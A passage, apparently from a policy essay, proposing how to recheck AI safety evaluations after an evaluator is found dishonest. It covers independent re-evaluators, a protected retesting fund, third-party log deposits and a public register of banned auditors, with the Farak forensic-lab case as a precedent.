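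An evaluator with no link to the case should do the rechecking, and a body other than the licensing authority should choose it. The developer wants to keep its old passes, and the authority that approved the original evaluator may want to play down its mistake. In the Farak case, the state attorney general's office, which was prosecuting her, withheld evidence that her drug use had lasted much longer than the office had claimed. A judge later found that two of the office's former lawyers had committed a fraud on the court. Kalkar and colleagues would keep a protected reserve in the pooled fund to pay for retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The authority could recover the cost from the evaluator at fault, if that evaluator could still pay.

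Rechecking also requires evidence that the evaluator under investigation doesn't control. The records that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep are little help if the auditor invented them. An evaluator could instead deposit its logs with a third party on the day it signs a report.

The authority should also penalise the individuals responsible. If it revoked only the firm's licence, a dishonest evaluator could join another firm, while honest colleagues lost their jobs. A public register of banned individuals, with the reason for each ban and the tests a person must pass to return, would let employers check applicants.
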